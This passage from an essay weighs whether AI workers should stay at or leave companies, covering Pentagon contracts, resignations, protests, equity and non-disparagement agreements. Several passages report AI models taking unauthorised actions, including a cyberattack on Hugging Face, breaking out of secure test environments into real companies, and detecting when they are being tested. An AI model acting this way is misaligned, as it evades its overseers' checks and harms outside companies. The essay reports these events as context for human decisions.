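The weapons clause stops the model from directing a weapon only where the law or the Pentagon's own policy requires human control. For other weapons, OpenAI relies on the contract's restriction to cloud use, arguing that an autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device itself. It also says that the contract fixes the relevant laws and policies as they stand today, so the government can't loosen the limits by changing them. OpenAI could cancel the contract if the Pentagon broke its terms.

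Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* argued that OpenAI's claim about surveillance appeared to be "misleading at best", and The Intercept (2026) complained that the company had offered the public no proof. On 2 March, OpenAI published stronger wording, which covered data bought from commercial brokers and excluded intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency unless they signed a new agreement. Amodei had raised the danger of purchased data four days earlier, so his public refusal may have improved a competitor's terms.

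Altman and Amodei announced nearly the same limits on harm but accepted different assurances that the Pentagon would respect them. An OpenAI engineer who objects to mass surveillance could stay without compromising her principles if she trusts the safeguards. If her trust is misplaced, she may be contributing to the surveillance she opposes, and without a security clearance she has almost no way to find out.

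### A resignation and a joint letter

Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics at OpenAI since November 2024, resigned in March 2026 over the Pentagon agreement and said she did so on principle. She wrote that AI had an important role in national security, but that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". According to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal*, she was concerned that the company had announced the deal before defining its safeguards well enough. She also expressed "deep respect" for Altman and said she would keep working on AI for physical machines.

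She did not say that OpenAI's model would be used for either purpose, and OpenAI insisted that it would not. Her limit seems to have been about how carefully her employer made a decision about killing and surveillance. The usual limits on harm, closeness and pay don't cover this. Someone with such a limit might accept the same contract after a proper debate, and might leave a company that reached a good decision carelessly.

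Staff at Google and OpenAI signed a joint letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking the leaders of both companies to keep refusing the Pentagon's demands for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* counted more than 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google. The total later rose to nearly a thousand, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

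A joint refusal would have answered the objection that a competitor will do the work. If only OpenAI or only Google refuses, the Pentagon can turn to the other, but if every leading company refuses, it has to accept their limits or use weaker models. The attempt failed quickly, as OpenAI announced its deal the day after staff began signing the letter and Google followed in April. Both companies say their terms address the two uses in the letter, so their leaders could claim to have respected its aims even though they did not hold out with Anthropic.

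Signing also didn't commit anyone to leaving. Nolan knew of at least one resignation at OpenAI by 10 March, Kalinowski's. Andreas Kirsch, who had said he was ashamed of Google's contract, resigned from the company in October, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*.

### Protest and dismissal at Microsoft

Hossam Nasr joined Microsoft in 2021, straight after finishing a computer science degree. He told In These Times, in *AI’s Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*, that he had considered it one of the "lesser evil" technology companies, and felt he had to work at a big one because that was how his field defined success. He later learned that Azure, the cloud service he worked on, supplied AI tools to Israel's military during the war in Gaza. By his account, he had unknowingly done work he would have objected to,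 so pay had not weakened his objection.

Nasr stayed and helped to found a protest group, No Azure for Apartheid. In October 2024 he organised a vigil on Microsoft's campus for people killed in Gaza, and the company dismissed him by telephone the next day. It dismissed four more workers in August 2025 after further protests, including a sit-in at the office of its president, Brad Smith, Reuters reported at the time. Microsoft said the four had seriously breached its policies. Because Microsoft dismissed all five, their departures don't show how long they would have stayed if it had tolerated their protests.

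On 6 August 2025 the *Guardian* and two Israeli publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinian civilians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, and the company hired a law firm to investigate. In September it cut off some of the unit's cloud and AI services after finding evidence that supported parts of the reports, according to Dawn's *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025). Smith told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that he knew many of them cared about the subject.

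The decision fell far short of the protesters' demand that Microsoft stop supplying Israel's military. Amnesty International noted that Microsoft still provided the defence ministry with other products, including for military purposes. The cut-off may not have ended the surveillance. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the unit appears to have moved its recordings within days of the *Guardian* report, and intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon instead.

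It is also unclear how much credit the protesters deserve. They had campaigned for more than a year, but Microsoft opened this review only after journalists reported a specific breach of its terms. Staff pressure may have made the company act on the report sooner, but until the journalists produced evidence, managers could keep saying they knew of no breach.

### What surveys say about defence work

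Letters and protests attract people with strong objections, so surveys are a better guide to how common those objections are. The best known is *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"*, a 2020 report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which surveyed 160 AI professionals in the United States. Its title comes from two respondents' views of working with the Pentagon. Roughly three-quarters of respondents were positive or neutral about working on Pentagon-funded AI projects, and about a quarter were negative.

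That result is compatible with the strong opposition to lethal autonomous weapons that *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* found among machine learning researchers. A question about Pentagon funding covers logistics and medical research as well as weapons, and few of the researchers strongly opposed military logistics. Both surveys came before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and before armed forces began using large language models, either of which could have shifted opinion.

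Abdalla and colleagues' 2026 survey is newer, but it covers final-year students and recent graduates. Nearly half of them were unconcerned about military use of their labour. Researchers could measure how many engineers in defence jobs had objections that the salary overcame. They could ask a group of engineers what they think of a particular job and the lowest salary they would accept for it, then follow the same group to see which jobs they take.

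Threats to resign also need to be checked against what people later do. Almost a third of the machine learning researchers said they would resign, or threaten to, if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. Few resignations are known at OpenAI and Google, but this does not prove that such people didn't mean what they said. Both companies say their contracts restrict autonomous weapons, so an employee who believes them has not yet faced the situation in which she said she would leave.

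## Working at an AI company one believes to be dangerous

Some AI researchers think the technology they are building could kill everyone, whoever buys it. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). Hubinger, who was still working at Anthropic, added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

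Other researchers have given similar figures. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers that Nolan cites, the typical respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something about as bad. The figure was 10 per cent when the question was specifically about people losing control of advanced AI.

A worker in a cigarette factory can look up how many people smoking kills, but the catastrophe Hubinger fears has not happened and, by his own estimate, may well never happen. Two people at Anthropic could agree that the risk is 10 per cent, yet one might stay and the other leave because they disagree about whether their work increases or reduces it.

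### The case for taking the job

People who want to make AI safer have a practical reason to work where the strongest models are. OpenAI told reporters in September that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best released model. Outsiders could study Astra, but they needed OpenAI's permission or a job there to look for dangerous behaviour in its successor. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were also in the best position to find out why models their companies were still testing internally had taken unauthorised actions, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face.

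A second argument would justify the company as well as the job. Coxon described his Anthropic colleagues as "locked in a race to get there first", on the theory that no rival would act as responsibly. Whether the theory works depends partly on how much one more competitor speeds up the race. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 12 per cent if a careless company builds superintelligence first, and 8 per cent if a careful one does. If a careful company joins a race between careless ones and has an even chance of winning, the risk falls from 12 to 10 per cent (half of 8 plus half of 12). But if its entry makes everybody hurry, and the hurry adds more than 2 percentage points, the overall risk rises. If the careful company has only a one-in-four chance of winning, the overall risk rises if the hurry adds more than 1 point.

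These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Staff at several companies could each believe that theirs is the careful one, and they can't all be right. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon told Axios he had sometimes noticed "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead. Exaggerating how careless rivals are would make almost any company's entry look helpful.

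A safety researcher can take the job without accepting this argument. She can wish that Anthropic had never existed and still think it will be less dangerous if she works there.

Insiders can also warn the public and put pressure on managers. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions. Nolan attributes these steps partly to concerns like those in the letter. OpenAI nevertheless started training its more powerful model on 28 August. Staff pressure may have given the companies some time to investigate, but it did not stop them from building stronger systems.

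### The case against

*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, advises engineers against working at leading AI companies. It argues that no company has outlined a workable way to align AI smarter than people, and that one more researcher is unlikely to improve the odds much, even if she resists the incentives around her. If she does discover something important, her contract may forbid her from taking it elsewhere. Companies also spend most of their resources on making models more capable. Since nobody knows when a model becomes catastrophically dangerous, the post considers all of this work irresponsible on balance.

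The lack of a workable approach could equally be a reason to recruit more researchers, so the argument against joining depends heavily on what else a researcher could do. Someone who could study the same problem at a university, publish everything and criticise any company has less reason to join than someone whose research requires an unreleased model.

Safety work can speed up the race too. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also improves the product, and sales help pay for the next model. Respected safety researchers may also make a company look more trustworthy than it is, as Liguori thought her work on power grids did for Google. Some critics worry that companies create "safety-washed" jobs for this purpose. Others say ethically motivated people who might have accepted academic salaries went to the companies instead, leaving universities and governments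 with fewer independent critics.

The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports a different complaint from Coxon, who thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure it operates under, but did not call it fake. If he is right, a sincere and talented safety researcher could do useful work without making the company safe enough.

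The writer Cal Newport found the replies from Coxon's colleagues more shocking than the resignation. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he criticises people who announce such a risk and keep building. This criticism is hard to answer for someone with a strong participation motive, because a worse rival doesn't make their own part in the danger acceptable to them. Someone who cares only about outcomes could answer that leaving would make the catastrophe more likely. But Samuel Marks, who leads another team at Anthropic, said the companies keep building because of both fear of less responsible competitors and commercial pressure, which doesn't justify their behaviour.

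### What 80,000 Hours recommends

80,000 Hours generally advises against seriously harmful jobs but makes exceptions at frontier AI companies. Its article *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* recommends considering some jobs because much important safety, governance and security work happens inside these companies. Security staff, for example, can make it harder for criminals or foreign governments to steal a powerful model. The original version, by Koehler and colleagues (2023), warned that the vast majority of jobs at these companies probably speed up AI development, including many outside research and engineering.

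80,000 Hours became more worried over the following year and revised its advice. Koehler (2024) summarised the new view as "it's complicated", because the answer depends on the role, the type of work and the company. The advice takes into account both how close the work is to the harm and what outcomes it leads to. 80,000 Hours would want a much better reason from an engineer who makes models faster than from a colleague who tests them for dangerous behaviour.

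In 2024 critics asked 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from its job board, arguing that the company had been reckless and manipulative. The person who ran the board agreed that OpenAI had been significantly manipulative, and had lost confidence that it would prioritise the most serious risks. 80,000 Hours had already limited its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work, but it kept those because people might still do good in them.

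A critic replied that few readers of a public job board have the experience to tell a useful safety job from one that only looks useful, and that working at an AI company could distort their idea of what safety means. Another complained that the warnings belonged next to the advertisements, because a job-seeker might never open the separate article. Someone can accept these criticisms without believing that every safety job is harmful. If only one applicant in five can judge which jobs are useful, advertising the jobs widely could be a mistake even though that one applicant ought to apply.

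### Kokotajlo and the price of silence

Daniel Kokotajlo, who researched governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most thinking tasks). OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement. The journalist Kelsey Piper saw it and reported that it forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity (shares they had already earned), which was likely worth millions of dollars.

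When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. He was prepared to lose his equity, which made up 85 per cent of his family's net worth, to keep his freedom to speak.

Another former employee rejected the first agreement he received and consulted a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his shares and instead warned that he might be unable to sell them, according to documents that Vox reviewed. Employees of a private company usually depend on it to organise share sales, and OpenAI wrote in the new papers that it would exclude anyone who did not sign. Without signing, he would have kept his shares but had no obvious way to sell them.

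After the agreements became public in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not take vested equity from people who refused to sign. It also released most former employees from their promise not to criticise it. Kokotajlo therefore no longer risked his savings by refusing to sign.

His decision shows what he would give up to be able to criticise the company, but not the lowest pay he would have accepted to work there, since he had already done the work. He joined with substantial hope that OpenAI would become more responsible as the stakes rose, and left when he lost that hope.

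Some people sympathetic to Kokotajlo asked whether he could have done more good by signing the agreement and giving the money away. Suppose his equity could have paid for ten years of safety research. Refusing would then have done more good only if its benefits were worth more than those ten years. Those benefits went mostly beyond his own freedom to speak, because the publicity helped other former employees get back their right to criticise the company. He couldn't have known beforehand that OpenAI would give way, so the result doesn't settle whether refusing was a good gamble.

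The old agreements also make it harder to learn from earlier departures. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported that Kokotajlo said in August 2024 that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on long-term risks had left within months. Several had given no reason. Before May 2024, their silence could have meant either that they had no complaint or that they could not afford to make one.

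### The resignations of 2026

*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that safety researchers left OpenAI and Anthropic within a week of each other in February 2026. One was Mrinank Sharma, who had joined Anthropic after his doctorate and led safety research there. In his resignation letter, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", both in himself and in the organisation. The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises* quotes his remark that staff constantly faced pressures "to set aside what matters most". The difficulty he describes in keeping to one's values at work is close to what Bandura's theory would predict.

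Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, so his work made models more capable. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any of its shares, and said he was leaving the industry altogether. Mills reports that Coxon had not seen the company compromise on safety but expected it to, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". His limit was therefore based on what he expected the company to do.

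*Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that Coxon also urged other staff to rethink their work. His announcement had 169 million views within days. According to paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, replied that he and Coxon agreed on far more than they disputed, but he still planned to keep building AI. In an essay, Amodei urged the whole industry to slow its most advanced work. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk supported him.

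Amodei and Coxon could thus agree about the danger and still choose differently. A slowdown that applied to everyone would not give a rival the lead, whereas one researcher's resignation does not slow anyone else. Coxon's departure may have mattered more as a warning than as lost labour. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk after his post, which the executives' statements increased. Part of the warning's force came from people who had stayed, such as Hubinger and Marks. Without them, readers could more easily have dismissed Coxon as a recent recruit who disliked his job.

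Several people left Google DeepMind too. Bilal Chughtai, who had worked there on safety and alignment, warned that AI could "kill all humans" and that time to prevent this might be running out, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could ‘kill all humans’* (2026). He was still optimistic that people could develop AI safely. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *又一位研究员发布离职警告 谷歌前员工：AI可能害死所有人* (2026) reported that his online profile listed a job at BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that trains people in AI safety. Josh Engels, who had recently left the company's safety team, warned of "immense harm" within five years, according to Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’* (2026).

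Robert O'Callahan explained most directly how his own job contributed to the danger. His team was designing chips that would make AI faster and much cheaper, and he thought AI was already advancing too fast. He enjoyed the work, liked his colleagues and was well paid, but he told them that as a follower of Jesus he could not ignore its effects, as 凤凰网's *谷歌员工因担忧超级智能辞职* (2026) reported. His concern about speed is an outcome motive, while his religious reason is closer to a participation motive. A Catholic theologian might have called his work material cooperation and asked how close the chips were to the harm. O'Callahan thought the risk of catastrophe was probably high enough to make pursuing superintelligence in the near future irresponsible, though he did not think catastrophe was certain.

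*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left the company and argued in *The Atlantic* that AI companies should operate like nuclear power plants. Nuclear plant staff work with something dangerous under strict rules, so an engineer who accepts the comparison could return to AI work if companies adopted such rules. Someone who thinks that nobody should build superintelligence could not return even then.

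### Whether shares affect judgement

Owning shares in an AI company gives an employee a financial reason to hope that a long pause in development is unnecessary, because a pause could lower the company's value. In September 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. At that valuation, an employee who owned one millionth of the company would have about $2 million on paper, and she would lose about $1 million if a pause halved the company's value.

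The best evidence that shares affect behaviour is about people staying silent, because OpenAI put the threat to their equity in writing. The evidence that shares keep people in their jobs is weaker. Mills points out that others who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had worked at their companies for years and had presumably received their stock before leaving. Even if she is right, they may have stayed that long because they became worried only recently. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares, but he had spent much less time earning them.

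It is even harder to establish whether shares change what people believe. In the experiments with investment advisers, a commission of a few cents biased people's advice, so it would be surprising if millions of dollars had no effect on anyone. But the experiments can't show what a particular Anthropic employee would think without her shares.

Public statements by staff count against the simplest version of the suspicion, which is that shareholders deny the danger. Hubinger's estimate is at least as high as the typical answer in the 2022 survey. Marks says senior employees are the most concerned, and senior employees usually own more shares. They may also know more about the models, which could outweigh any effect of the money. Shares might instead influence whether staff believe their own company is more careful than its rivals. A person can believe this while thinking the danger is enormous,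 and it gives her a reason to stay.

Some outsiders suspect the opposite, that staff exaggerate the risk because a technology powerful enough to end the world sounds valuable. Coxon said that his warning was not a marketing stunt and that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, though, and he criticised both companies. His warning could have raised the value of those shares by attracting investors or lowered it by bringing regulation closer. O'Callahan said he had seen no firm evidence that people were talking up the risk to raise share prices or shut out competitors. That is one former employee's impression, but he was condemning the companies' work and had no obvious reason to protect them.

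A better test would be to ask new employees how careful their company is before they know what shares they will get, ask again a year later, and compare their answers with those of similar people paid entirely in cash. If opinions of the company rose more among the employees who received shares, the shares would be a likely cause. Finding that staff think better of their company than outsiders do would not show that shares affect opinions, since people who distrust a company are less likely to join it.

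### Deciding in advance when to leave

Someone who joins despite her doubts can write down which events would make her leave, before she has shares, friends or a reputation at the company. Her list then records what she thought when she had less to lose. Suppose a new safety researcher lists four such events.

| She will leave if | How she would find out | How the condition could fail |
|---|---|---|
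| The company drops a published safety commitment | She compares the old and new versions | Managers keep the wording but redefine a term |
| Managers release a model that failed a safety test | Only if she works close to the decision | They change the test so that the model passes |
| An AI model hacks a real company without instructions | News or internal reports | By the time it happens, it seems like a small step |
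| She thinks the risk of catastrophe is above 20 per cent | She has to ask herself regularly | She lowers her estimate to avoid leaving |

Two of these events have happened. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed a pledge to halt development of its models if it could not control their risks. Marks wrote that models from several developers had recently broken out of secure test environments and into real companies. If she had joined Anthropic with this list before either event, she would have had to resign or explain to herself why the list was wrong.

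Gradual change is a particular danger. Coxon told Axios that models detecting when people are testing them had once been science fiction and was now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". A researcher who would have been alarmed by this in 2023 might have grown used to it by 2026 as new models came out. The written list lets her notice this change in herself, though it can't prevent it.

She can make the list harder to evade by giving a copy to a friend who doesn't work in AI and agreeing to leave if a condition on it is met, unless she can persuade the friend that the condition was a mistake. She then has to justify staying, when normally her reasons for leaving would have to outweigh her salary and habits. She also needs enough savings to live on while she looks for work. Before joining, she should ask to read any agreement she would have to sign on leaving, since Kokotajlo learned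 the financial terms attached to his silence only when he was leaving.

Even a researcher with a well-kept list may act too late. If nobody can tell beforehand which model will be catastrophically dangerous, as the forum post argues, the first clear sign could be the catastrophe itself. Coxon left without waiting for Anthropic to cut corners. A researcher who waits for a definite event is betting that there will be a warning and that she will have time to act on it.

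The list could also make her leave at the wrong time. Hassabis thought that people who set rules years ahead would probably set the wrong ones, and a researcher's first condition for leaving might be met in the same week that managers ask her to write a stronger commitment. She could allow for this by promising only to reconsider her job when a condition is met. But then she would be deciding with her shares, colleagues and salary in mind, which is what she wrote the list to avoid.
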